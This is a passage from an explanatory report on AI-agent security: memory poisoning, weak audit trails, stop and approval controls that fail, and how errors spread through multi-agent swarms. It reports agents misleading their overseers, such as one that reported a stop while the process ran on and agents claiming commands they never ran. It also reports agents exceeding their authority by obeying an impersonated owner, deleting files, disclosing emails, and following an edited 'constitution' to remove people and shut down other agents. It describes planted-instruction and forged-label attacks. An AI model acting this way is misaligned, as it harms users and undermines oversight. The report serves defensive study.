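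| Retrieved | The framework loads the file or searches the database | Nothing in the agent's answer | Whether the note seems relevant, if there is a search |
| Placed in the context | The note joins her instructions and the day's invoices | Nothing in the agent's answer | In some projects, whether the text fits |
| Deleted | She or the agent removes the file or entry | That the file is gone | Nothing about copies |

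Products differ, but the gaps in the last column are common. Li and colleagues found that coding agents create notes with no review, size limit or provenance record, and that no rule governs which tasks may read them later.

At each step, the note can lose information the employee would need to judge it. The agent may leave out the supplier's name when it writes the note, and a summary may drop the words "this order". When the framework retrieves the note, it reads like the employee's own preference.

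### What summaries lose and keep

A model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a session approaches that limit, or when the user asks, many frameworks have the model replace older messages with a summary. This process is called compaction.

Compaction can drop a standing rule. The employee might begin the morning by telling the agent to ask her before entering anything from a new supplier. A summary made after 28 invoices could accurately list the finished work and the 12 invoices that remain, but omit her rule. Following that summary, the agent would then enter invoices from new suppliers without asking her. Li and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 on this kind of loss, though they did not test it themselves. A limit in the accounting tool's code would survive compaction because it isn't part of the text that the model condenses.

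Pirch and colleagues warn that compaction can also preserve a tool's error or an attacker's text, which can then influence the agent's later behaviour. For example, if the accounting service fails for a minute, a summary might record that a supplier does not exist.

Condensing text has one security benefit, since it can drop an attacker's instruction as easily as a user's. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of storing text and found that intact passages were the most vulnerable to planted instructions. Layered summaries weakened the instructions somewhat, and splitting text into separate facts weakened them more. Relying on this would be unwise, because the same process may discard the employee's rule and keep the supplier's.

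### When a stranger's text becomes a preference

Memory poisoning means planting text in an agent's memory to affect its later work. Researchers first studied it in fixed collections of documents that a model searched. With agents, an attacker may not need access to the memory, because the agent saves the text itself.

Some attackers can write to an agent's memory directly. Pirch and colleagues tested four assistants and found that a malicious skill changed the memory of OpenClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot, even with Nanobot's sandbox on. The test did not apply to the fourth, IronClaw.

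*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less access. The attacker could add text to one tool result, as the sender of an email or the author of a shared document could, and did nothing afterwards. The attack did not alter the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool results.

The researchers joined simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks into 93 sequences of three to 35 sessions. Each session began with a fresh context plus whatever the memory system retrieved, so the planted text could reach later sessions only through memory. They tested five open-source memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and counted how often, in sessions after the one with the planted text, the agent did what the attacker wanted.

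| Memory system | What it stores | Runs where the text entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | Layers of memory | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
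| Graphiti | A graph of things and their relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

The share of later tasks affected is the product of two factors:

*P*(affected) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(affected, given retrieved)

For A-MEM, this gives 0.90 × 0.23, or 0.21. The second factor was close to 0.25 in four of the systems and 0.14 in Mem0, so most of the difference between the systems came from retrieval. Graphiti, for instance, nearly always stored the planted text but often didn't return it. In one banking run, it saved the text word for word, but the facts it retrieved left out the instruction.

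Letta's last two figures are almost equal, which suggests that the planted instruction usually either failed completely or influenced most of the later tasks. In A-MEM, it influenced more runs but fewer tasks in each.

Yang and colleagues then had another model refine the planted text for each memory system. The share of runs affected rose in all five systems, to between 30% for Graphiti and 71% for A-MEM. With the original text, the attack succeeded more often in the session where the agent first read it than in later tasks, but the refined text made it more successful in later tasks in every system. In A-MEM, for example, the refined attack succeeded in 19% of first sessions and 44% of later tasks.

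The researchers selected the refined text for its later effect, so some shift was to be expected. Even so, a security test that ends with the first session would miss most of this harm. The researchers suggest that an instruction may look like an established requirement once it appears in several memories, and the lack of provenance makes that mistake easier.

### How long the effect lasts

To measure persistence, Yang and colleagues ran 31 longer sequences of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four kinds of task. In four of the memory systems, the effect faded as more sessions passed after the agent read the text. In Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks, including those more than 30 sessions later. For an agent that runs once each working day, 30 sessions would be six weeks.

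Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which exaggerates the danger for someone who has used an agent for months. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the planted text had more competition, and the share of later tasks affected ranged from zero in Letta to 5% in Memora. But small rates add up over a run, and 45% of Memora's runs still had at least one affected task.

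*MemPoison* reports corruption rates of 55% to 67% across ten agents with no added defence. These are much higher than most of the rates above, but the two benchmarks use different tasks and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Both show that outside content can poison memory. In *MemPoison*, text from a tool result or another agent did more damage than text in the user's own messages.

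All these rates come from simulations, so they don't measure how many real users have had their agents' memory poisoned. As evidence that the risk extends beyond simulations, Yang and colleagues cite threat reports that Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 and the security company Socket published between October 2025 and May 2026.

A false note doesn't always matter. Li and colleagues put a wrong date in a file and gave coding agents two tasks that depended on the date, renewing a certificate and respecting a ban on changes. In 30 runs, the agents never acted on the false date, because they checked the computer's clock. The invoice agent has no independent way to check whether its user prefers amounts before or after tax.

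### Wrong projects, lost updates and leftover copies

Memory can also cause problems even when no note is false or malicious. Li and colleagues tested, mostly in scripted runs, how Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI handle notes. In all three products, text that the agent wrote to a memory file came back as instructions in the next session.

A note in a project's file loaded only in that project, but a note in the user-level file loaded in every project. If the employee also used the agent for payroll, a user-level note about entering amounts before tax would be in the agent's context for that work too.

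A second fault can occur when two programs change the same file. If the agent reads a note file, the employee adds a line, and the agent then saves a version based on the old text, her line is lost. In the scripted runs, a shell command overwrote newer content this way in all three products, as did the built-in write tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Only Claude Code's write tool detected that the file had changed and blocked the write.

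Real models avoided the problem by rereading or appending in all 99 valid runs, 30 with notes and 69 with other files. Another 12 runs were inconclusive because the write did not finish.

The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is 96% if the 99 valid runs are treated as one sample, and 89% for the 30 runs with notes alone. This is good evidence for one model, but another might skip the second reading. Rereading also leaves a short gap before the write in which someone else can change the file. A version check at the moment of saving would close that gap.

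Deletion was less reliable. After a script deleted a memory file, the note's text remained in the session transcript in all three products. Web content that an agent had fetched also stayed in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. Li and colleagues add that nobody keeps track of the copies in summaries, search databases and backups, and that notes written by a skill can remain after the user uninstalls it.

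Copies can also keep a poisoned instruction in use. In MemoryDojo, an agent that acted on planted text could save a record of its actions that also contained the instruction. With the refined text, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved the poisoned instruction retrieved at least one of these copies, often together with the original. A user who deleted only the original note would therefore often have left a copy in place.

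### Remedies and what they cost

A provenance label records who or what supplied each note. Pirch and colleagues and Li and colleagues recommend such labels, and the system Zou and colleagues propose would attach a trust label to every memory item. Labels require little effort from the user, but they become hard to maintain when a summary combines the user's instruction with a supplier's. They work best when code enforces them. If the model only reads the label, planted text can contradict the label, and a wrong label can mislead the model, as wrong owner names did in the password experiments by So and colleagues.

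The user could also review each note before the agent saves it. This is reasonable for an agent that writes three notes a morning, but much less so for software that extracts dozens of facts from every session. Approval fatigue would soon set in, as it does with tool calls. A reviewer who sees only "enter amounts before tax" might also approve it without knowing where it came from. Yang and colleagues report in *MemPoison* that automated filters can also admit notes that become harmful only later, when the agent retrieves them together or when something triggers them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

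Keeping old versions lets a user restore the memory to an earlier state. This is the best remedy for an overwritten note, but it is harder to use against poisoning, because she has to work out when the bad note arrived and loses the good notes saved since. Restoring the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email. Keeping old versions also conflicts with deletion, because they still contain whatever she wanted to erase.

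Keeping a separate memory for each kind of task is the simplest way to stop notes from spreading between them. In MemoryDojo, planted text sometimes affected unrelated kinds of task in four of the five systems, which separation would prevent. But the effect was stronger within the same kind of task, and separation doesn't prevent that. It also means that a preference the user explained in one project doesn't carry over to the next.

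*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* argues that the conflict between usefulness and security is inherent, since saving and retrieving more text helps with long tasks but also gives an attacker more openings. The MemoryDojo runs with about 50 earlier conversations allow a rough comparison, because the researchers also tested how well each system could answer a question about those conversations:

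| Memory system | Correct answers about earlier conversations | Later tasks that retrieved the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 77% | 38% |
| Memora | 75% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 70% | 5% |
| Letta | 65% | 8% |
| Mem0 | 64% | 19% |

The two systems with the best recall were also the most exposed, which fits the argument. Graphiti is the exception, because its recall was only seven percentage points below A-MEM's but it retrieved the planted text about one-seventh as often. The five systems differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the reason, but it suggests that developers can reduce exposure considerably while keeping most of the benefit.

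There is much less evidence for the remedies than for the faults. Li and colleagues list their remedies as open problems, and Yang and colleagues leave a systematic test of defences to later work. Code-enforced labels and separate memory for unrelated tasks seem the best place to start because they require little effort from the user.

### The supplier's note at work

Suppose each of the 40 invoices that arrive every morning is for €500 plus €100 tax. The agent should enter €600 for each, but it enters €500 when the note about the special order is in its context.

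The accounts then fall another €4,000 short each morning. If the employee notices after five mornings, the error has reached 200 invoices and €20,000. The protections from earlier sections don't help, because every entry is below the accounting tool's limit of €5,000, the traffic goes only to permitted addresses, and the agent touches no file outside its folder. A reviewer looking for unusual amounts might also miss the error, because every total is wrong by the same proportion.

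If the framework had stored the supplier's name with the note and applied the note only to that supplier, the error would have come to only €500 over the five days, assuming one invoice a morning from that supplier. Limiting the note to the one order would have prevented even that. Because the note has no label, the employee has to correct 200 entries, delete the note, and search the agent's daily summaries for any sentence that repeats it.

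## Poor auditability: records an agent can alter and stops that do not hold

Before the employee can correct the 200 wrong entries, she has to find out that a supplier's note caused them. For this she needs an audit trail, a record for reconstructing what happened. It should show who asked for the work, which input led to each action, what permission the agent used, and what changed outside the agent's own system.

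What frameworks usually keep is a transcript. Its main purpose is to let a session continue, and it answers each question only in part.

| Question | What the transcript usually contains | What the employee still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The message or scheduled event that started the run | Whether the message really came from the named sender |
| Which input led to the action? | The messages and tool results that came before it | Which of them made the agent enter €500 instead of €600 |
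| What permission did the agent use? | The tool's name and arguments | Which key the tool used, and which approval covered it |
| What changed outside? | The accounting service's reply | Whether the reply was accurate, and whether anything else changed |

Li and colleagues found that coding agents had only partial tool logs, with no record linking an input to its effect. They also note that an agent can claim to have run a command that it did not run. Investigators should therefore trust the framework's record of a tool call more than the agent's description of its work.

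Times need similar caution. When a tool returned a false time, the coding agents accepted it in all 15 runs. The timestamps in their transcripts followed the computer's clock in all 15 runs that the researchers checked, so they are the better guide to the order of events, provided nobody has edited the file.

### One account for the employee and her agent

The accounting service keeps its own record of changes, which the agent normally can't edit. But the agent logs in with the employee's account. If she enters one invoice by hand while the agent enters 40, the service records 41 entries under her name. All of them come from the same computer and nothing in them identifies the one she typed, so either she or the agent could be blamed for the other's mistake.

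An attack can be hard to spot. Microsoft (2026) describes a finance agent that answers analysts' questions about suppliers. The maintainer of an outside tool changes its description, and the new text leads the agent to send a summary of unpaid invoices along with an ordinary request. The agent's database query uses the analyst's permissions, and the data goes to a server the company has approved. Each action looks normal by itself, so the default settings may not raise an alert.

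One remedy is to give each agent its own identity. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, explains that Microsoft's business software now does this for the agents it manages. Each agent has a directory entry with named owners, a record of its sign-ins and a risk score, though companies may need an extra licence to see all of it.

A separate identity doesn't settle who was responsible if the agent still acts with the user's authority. The security company Red Canary quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says that assistive agents receive "delegated permissions" that let them act on behalf of a signed-in user. The accounting service would have to record both names, as in "invoice agent, for the employee". If it recorded only the employee's name, someone reading the accounts couldn't tell that the agent had acted.

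Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project but doesn't set a logging standard that developers could follow. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on topics including auditing and non-repudiation, which means having enough proof of an action that whoever took it can't credibly deny it. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority. It would adapt existing login and authorization standards such as OAuth.

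### Transcripts that the agent can rewrite

On an ordinary computer, the operating system's kernel writes the security log, and the programs being monitored can't change it. But in an agent framework, the agent's own software writes the transcript file, often in a place where the agent's tools can also write.

If the agent made a mistake, the transcript is probably accurate, since nobody had a reason to alter it. But a clean transcript proves very little if an attacker steered the agent, because it would look the same whether the agent had done nothing wrong or had removed the evidence.

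Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents could rewrite their own transcripts. Claude Code and Codex CLI could do so in bypass mode. Gemini CLI had no rule protecting the transcript and blocked the attempt only because a general filter rejected the form of the shell command.

The researchers then added a harmless false record to saved sessions and resumed them. Each of the three products loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight runs. Each ignored a record in the wrong format in all six runs, so the products checked a record's format but not where it came from. The researchers' first false record had the wrong format, and if they had stopped there, they would have concluded that resuming a session was safe.

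Someone investigating would find a request in the altered transcript that the employee never made, and the agent would treat that request as hers in its later work. This requires no prompt injection through a web page or document, but whoever adds the record must already be able to write to the user's files, so Li and colleagues don't consider the behaviour an exploit on its own. Resuming a session also did not restore its earlier permission mode, so a session that had run in bypass mode did not automatically regain those permissions.

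### Tasks that keep running after a stop

When something goes wrong, the employee will want to stop the agent before she investigates. Li and colleagues did five scripted runs with each of the three coding agents, in which they started background tasks and tried to stop the tasks with the product's own controls.

Codex CLI stopped the right process. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

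A framework often starts a command through a wrapper, a small shell process that launches the real program. If the task number refers only to the wrapper, ending the wrapper can leave the program running. The transcript would then contain a successful stop, while the program could still be changing files. To confirm that a task had stopped, the framework would have to track every process the task started and check that they had all ended.

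### Approval, cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks

Frameworks also offer controls over single actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls in six frameworks hold back actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or charging a card. The frameworks were LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft's Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, CrewAI, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, counted separately.

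Khan tested six frameworks with small workflows written in ordinary code, without a language model, so that any failure had to come from the framework. Khan defined failure for each test beforehand, and the results were the same in at least three separate computing environments. None of the frameworks met every expectation.

| Control | What an operator expects | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing sensitive takes effect before the decision | In the five frameworks that ask before an action, another action running in parallel took effect during the pause |
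| Rejection | The rejected action does not happen | In the same five, the action could already have happened |
| Resume | The framework does not repeat finished work | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action from before the pause; LlamaIndex, Agent Framework and Agents SDK did not |
| Cancellation | Running work stops | In all five Python frameworks, an action on a separate thread still took effect; in LangGraph's JavaScript version, so did an ordinary asynchronous action |
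| Timeout | Nothing takes effect after the deadline | Late actions took effect in both versions of LangGraph, in Agent Framework and in CrewAI, but not in LlamaIndex or Agents SDK |

CrewAI is missing from the approval results because it collects human feedback only after a tool has run. Agents SDK sensibly rejected time limits on tools it could not interrupt. LangGraph's Python version and Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one with the programming language's own facilities.

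The causes are ordinary design choices. Frameworks run independent steps in parallel to save time, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. Suppose the invoice agent asks the employee to approve a new supplier while a parallel branch emails that supplier a confirmation. The email goes out before she rejects the supplier. In Khan's tests, the parallel action finished before the framework handed control back to anyone who could answer, so answering faster wouldn't help.

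LangGraph repeats actions because it resumes a paused run by running the interrupted step again from the beginning. If a step enters €600 and then asks for approval, the agent enters the €600 again after the employee approves, and the accounts show €1,200. Cancellation fails because a program often can't interrupt a call that is already running on another thread, so the framework stops waiting for the call, which keeps running.

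Khan acknowledges that the frameworks imply these guarantees through their documentation and the names of their controls, without formally promising them. Developers could reasonably object that a pause in one branch was never supposed to freeze the others. Khan replies that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", not one branch of it, and that a maintainer has filed an issue about missing support for several pauses at once.

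In a further experiment, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions in the same parallel step as the request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions planned for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch. A developer can therefore rely on LangGraph's approval to hold back an action that has to wait for the approval's result, but not one that runs in the same step as the request.

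### How often the controls fail in practice

Workflows written for a test don't show how often this happens in real use, so Khan had four models choose the tool calls in LangGraph, on three tasks picked because they tend to produce parallel calls. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). The share ranged from zero for DeepSeek's model to 44% for GPT-4o. The action took effect during the pause in every run where the model issued the sensitive call alongside another call.

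The rate is probably much lower in everyday work. In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, the two models Khan tested mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time, though GPT-4o grouped several changes together in nine of 52 cases. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another model in the study, and may issue parallel calls more or less often.

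Khan also found 13 public reports of such failures in the issue trackers of LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work, five concern parallel pauses and two concern cancellation. No report describes an action that took effect while a person was still deciding, so the evidence for that harm comes only from Khan's tests. Users might not report it because they may never learn that the action came before their answer.

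### A gate outside the framework

Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that must admit every outside action before it happens. It holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, and blocks any action that was rejected, was already admitted, or comes from a cancelled run. The framework can still schedule its steps in the wrong order, but no action takes effect unless SoundGate releases it.

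SoundGate let no action through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs with live models. It also blocked the failures that Khan had measured in each of the six frameworks. In a small trial of legitimate work, all 20 approved changes went through, with a typical delay of about a millisecond.

These results hold only if every outside action passes through the gate. Connecting a tool to the gate takes only about 22 lines of Python, but someone has to find every tool that can change something. If the developer of the invoice agent connects the accounting tool but forgets the email tool, emails will still go out during a pause. Operating-system rules can block the forgotten tool's network access so that it fails visibly.

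SoundGate also needs a reliable way to recognize a repeated action. For the invoice agent, a label made of the supplier's name and invoice number would work well, because it would be the same on a second attempt to enter the same invoice. If the label were the invoice number alone and two suppliers both used number 1041, the gate would refuse the second supplier's invoice, which is annoying but visible. A label that changed with each attempt would be worse, because the gate would not recognize a repeat.

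Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so it would be useful for someone else to try SoundGate on a large existing product. But the checks so far were thorough enough to find faults in SoundGate, including one in an early version that could have released the same action twice.

### Logs outside the agent and what they expose

A log can be kept out of the agent's reach in the same way. Li and colleagues recommend an append-only log of every tool call, where software can add records but not change or remove old ones. Only about 5% of the projects Wei studied keep records that reveal tampering.

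A common way to reveal tampering is to chain the records together. For each new record *r*ᵢ, the software computes a fingerprint *h*ᵢ that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint and makes it impractical to find other data with the same fingerprint. If someone alters the third record, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But an agent that can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the chain, so a separate system has to keep the log, or at least its latest fingerprint.

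An external log can still be incomplete. If the agent runs a script through its shell, a log of tool calls contains the command but not everything the script did. Microsoft recommends comparing records from MCP servers with an agent's other behaviour, but a company can do this only if it has set up those servers to produce records and send them to its monitoring system.

Li and colleagues also want each action linked to the input that caused it. This is hard because the model's choice of action depends on its whole context. A framework can record that the context held the employee's instructions, an invoice and the supplier's note when the agent entered €500, but that record doesn't show which of them led to the entry. The employee could run the step again in a test account without the note and see whether the total changes. Even without that test, a list of three possible causes is much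 easier to check than a month of transcripts.

Saving the full context with every tool call would produce such a list, but it also copies sensitive text many times. The invoice agent makes 160 calls each morning. If its session keeps everything it reads, the first invoice is in the context for 158 of those calls and the last for two. The log would gain 3,200 copies of 40 invoices in one morning, many with suppliers' names and bank details. Storing each invoice once and referring to it by number would reduce this to 40 copies.

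Even one copy would give people who investigate an incident or maintain the log access to any sensitive data in it. An append-only log also conflicts with requests to delete personal information, because it is designed so that nobody can remove anything.

The log could hold only a fingerprint of each invoice. An investigator who later obtains the invoice from the supplier could confirm that it is the one the agent read. Fingerprints work poorly for short, predictable data. An amount up to €5,000, for example, has only 500,000 possible values in cents, and a computer can try them all almost at once to find the match. Using a secret key to compute the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the agent can't read the key.

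A reasonable compromise is to keep the tool calls, identities, times and fingerprints for years, and the full text in a separate store for perhaps 90 days, removing passwords and keys before saving anything. The employee noticed her error after five mornings, so the supplier's note would still be in the store. If the company found the error only in its annual accounts, the log would show which document had entered the agent's memory and when, but she would have to ask the supplier for the text.

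## Unsafe swarms: several agents sharing authority and messages

When several agents share a job, one of them can make a wrong entry because of a document that was never in its context. One agent may read the document, a second may repeat part of it, and a third may make the entry based on what the second passed along. Agents can also pass one another permissions and files, which gives a mistake or an attack more ways to spread.

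### How agents are grouped

Wei sorted the 70 agent projects by how they arrange sub-agents:

| Arrangement | Projects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 21 | No sub-agents |
| Basic spawning | 5 | An agent opens further sessions without a structured assignment |
| Delegation through a tool | 12 | An agent starts a sub-agent with a tool call that describes the task |
| Pipeline | 1 | Agents with fixed roles work one after another |
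| Coordinator with workers | 13 | A central agent gives tasks to specialized ones, as in Claude Code |
| Nested sub-agents | 9 | Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, as in OpenClaw and Codex |
| Event-driven group | 5 | Agents react to events without a central coordinator |
| Decentralized swarm | 4 | Agents coordinate among themselves |

In 39 of the 49 projects with several agents, one agent starts or directs the others. Most evidence from real products therefore concerns coordinated groups, while evidence about decentralized groups comes mainly from experiments. The counts don't include swarms that users build by putting separate agents in the same chat channel.

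### Permissions that pass to sub-agents

Under least privilege, a sub-agent that only has to summarize a file would get permission to read that file and nothing else. Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI narrow permissions this way by having a sub-agent try to write outside the project folder. They ran the test five times for each tool in each of three permission modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write there exactly when its parent could.

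An agent therefore could not get around its own limits by starting a sub-agent. But a sub-agent with a minor job could write to the same places as its parent. If a web page steers that sub-agent, the attacker gets the parent's file access without having to deceive the parent.

The test covered only file writes. Stored keys and network access probably follow the same pattern when the sub-agent runs under the same user account.

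### Sender labels

When a sub-agent finishes, the framework returns its report to the parent's model under a label naming the sender. The label and the report are both text in the same context, so a report can contain a line that looks like another label.

Li and colleagues had a sub-agent put a false label in its own report. Claude Code indented every line of the report and rewrote the false label. Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a JSON string, a format that marks where quoted text begins and ends. In both products, the parent's model could tell the false label from the real one. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so the parent's model could not tell the two labels apart.

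The researchers measured only how each product handled the label, not whether the false label misled a model. They also note that none of the products authenticates the sender, which would require proof of identity that can't be faked in a message. Even an authentic label identifies only the agent that wrote a report, not the web page or invoice that influenced it.

### Files that several agents change

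Operating systems let a program lock a file so that others can't change it at the same time. Li and colleagues found no such locks for agents that work in parallel, and no transactions, which make a group of changes succeed or fail together. The models tend to reread a file before changing it, but this is less reassuring in a large group, because the number of pairs of agents that can conflict rises from one with two agents to 45 with ten.

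Locks can cause deadlock. If two agents have each locked a file that the other needs, both wait forever. A framework with locks would therefore also have to detect deadlocks and make one agent release its lock.

### How one error reaches every agent

An agent often treats another agent's output as a fact to build on. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this with methods from the study of epidemics. They follow one false claim through a group and write *s*ᵢ(*t*) for the probability that agent *i* relies on it in round *t*:

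*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* receives. β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error passes the error on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The first term represents agents that keep the error, and the second represents agents that adopt it.

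The researchers fitted the model to groups in which agents message one another freely and estimated β, the probability that one message makes an agent adopt the claim, at 0.37. If messages act independently, an agent that hears the claim from three others in one round adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The correction rate, δ, was at most 0.025 in the four layouts they fitted, so agents rarely corrected the error once they had adopted it.

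The researchers measured the spread by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of six frameworks, every agent eventually repeated or relied on it, even in some groups with a reviewer.

Errors spread much further from a coordinator than from a worker. In LangGraph and CrewAI, arranged as a coordinator with workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached an infection rate of 100%, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The coordinator sends its output to every worker, whereas a worker's error spreads only if the coordinator accepts it.

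In tests by Xie and colleagues, a false claim was much more likely to reach a group's final result when it seemed to come from an authority, which makes unreliable sender labels a greater concern. When they inserted the claim as an ordinary message, it usually reached the final result in no more than about 12% of runs, although one framework reached 47% on one type of task. When they presented it as company policy, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

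### Instructions that agents copy to one another

A false claim spreads because other agents happen to reuse it, but an attacker can also write text that tells each agent to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six coding agents that shared a project. The researchers gave one agent a belief and a drive to spread it, but that agent could only send messages. Each agent ran for 30 turns, and another agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

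Harmless beliefs, such as a deep love of whales, spread in every model tested, although one model failed to record a belief about AI welfare in its memory. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash, the agents sent a request to the cloud computer's metadata service, which had nothing to do with their task.

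The researchers had refined the first agent's instructions over many rounds to make the beliefs spread, so the results are closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve than to what happens by accident. Still, few agents adopted the beliefs when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass them on. A short warning in each agent's system prompt stopped almost all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. The warning is easy to add and worth including, but it is only text in the context, so an attacker could refine a message to overcome it.

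In larger groups, an infection tends to keep growing if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that a contact passes it on. At *p* = 0.2, for example, that means more than five others.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured such growth in simulated groups of 30 agents, where planted text could spread through shared material. Early in the spread, each newly infected agent went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The number of infected agents rose steadily, by about one every two time steps, because the rate of encounters between agents limited the spread, then rose more slowly as uninfected agents ran out.

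Agents varied widely around this average. About 53% of infected agents infected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. An agent whose output many others read needs the most protection, as with the coordinator in LangGraph.

### Two weeks with live agents

Simulations leave out much of what happens when people and agents share ordinary chat and email. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of live agents. The six named agents ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. They worked on isolated virtual machines with persistent storage and unrestricted shell access, and they could use email and the chat service Discord and rewrite their own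 instructions.

The researchers describe eleven cases. In some, agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private emails or disabled their owner's email software. In one mostly constructive case, an agent taught another to download research papers.

In the first of three cases, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent detected that the permanent user number was different and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier mismatch and accepted the name. The researcher then got it to delete its memory and settings files and reassign administrative access. Putting the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions would help on Discord, but not on a service without reliable identifiers.

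In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added rules to the document that got Ash to remove people from the server and try to shut down other agents. Ash refused about half the time, but eventually complied every time after the researcher reworded the rules. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. This shows how the attack could reach a second agent, but not that Jarvis obeyed the document. The attack resembles memory poisoning, except that the attacker could keep changing the text after the agent had saved the link.

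In the third case, a researcher tried to trap agents in endless work. The researcher asked Ash to monitor a file that Ash's own checks would keep changing. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher later told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a new question.

The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The revised version says it lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled relay jobs. The case still shows that two agents can create work for each other without a defined end, but it is weak evidence that they would continue for days.

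A study like this can show that a failure is possible, because one example is enough, but not how often it occurs. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the group did not document every failed attempt. The study also can't show whether Kimi or Claude was safer, because the agents faced different people and requests.

The researchers also deliberately went against OpenClaw's security advice by giving untrusted people direct access to the agents, so their results apply most to users who have ignored or never seen that advice. Some attacks still failed. For example, one agent decoded a disguised message meant to spread to other agents and refused to publish it.

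### Loops and costs without a limit

A loop between agents can cost much more than the length of their conversation suggests, because a framework normally sends the earlier messages back to the model each time. If agents exchange *n* messages of *m* tokens each and keep the full history, the models have to read about

*m* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens of earlier messages. For 500 messages of 200 tokens, the agents write 100,000 tokens but read about 25 million. At an illustrative price of €2 per million, the reading costs €50. Doubling the number of messages makes it about four times as expensive. Summarizing old messages or reusing earlier computation would reduce the cost, but it would not end the loop.

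Nested sub-agents can grow even faster. If every agent starts three others, four levels below the first agent bring the total to

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

A limit of one level would keep the total at four. Li and colleagues found no limit on sub-agent depth or token use in the coding agents and platforms they surveyed. Some of the projects Wei studied do limit depth, but users can't assume their framework does.

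A depth limit doesn't stop two agents from messaging each other forever, since neither has to start a new agent. Stopping them requires a token budget for the whole task that counts every sub-agent's use and halts the work when it runs out. Li and colleagues point out that existing methods can detect such waste, but detection alone doesn't stop it. A budget that is too small can interrupt legitimate work.

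Other resources need limits too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher disabled an agent's mail server by sending about ten emails, each with a roughly 10 MB attachment.

### Whether more agents mean more risk

Each added agent increases risk if it has full permissions and reads outside content, because it gives an attacker another place to plant instructions and errors another way to spread through the group. But many failures seen in groups can also happen with a single agent, including seven of the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, among them the false owner and the disclosed emails. Running ten agents with the same weakness is serious, but the remedy is the same as for one.

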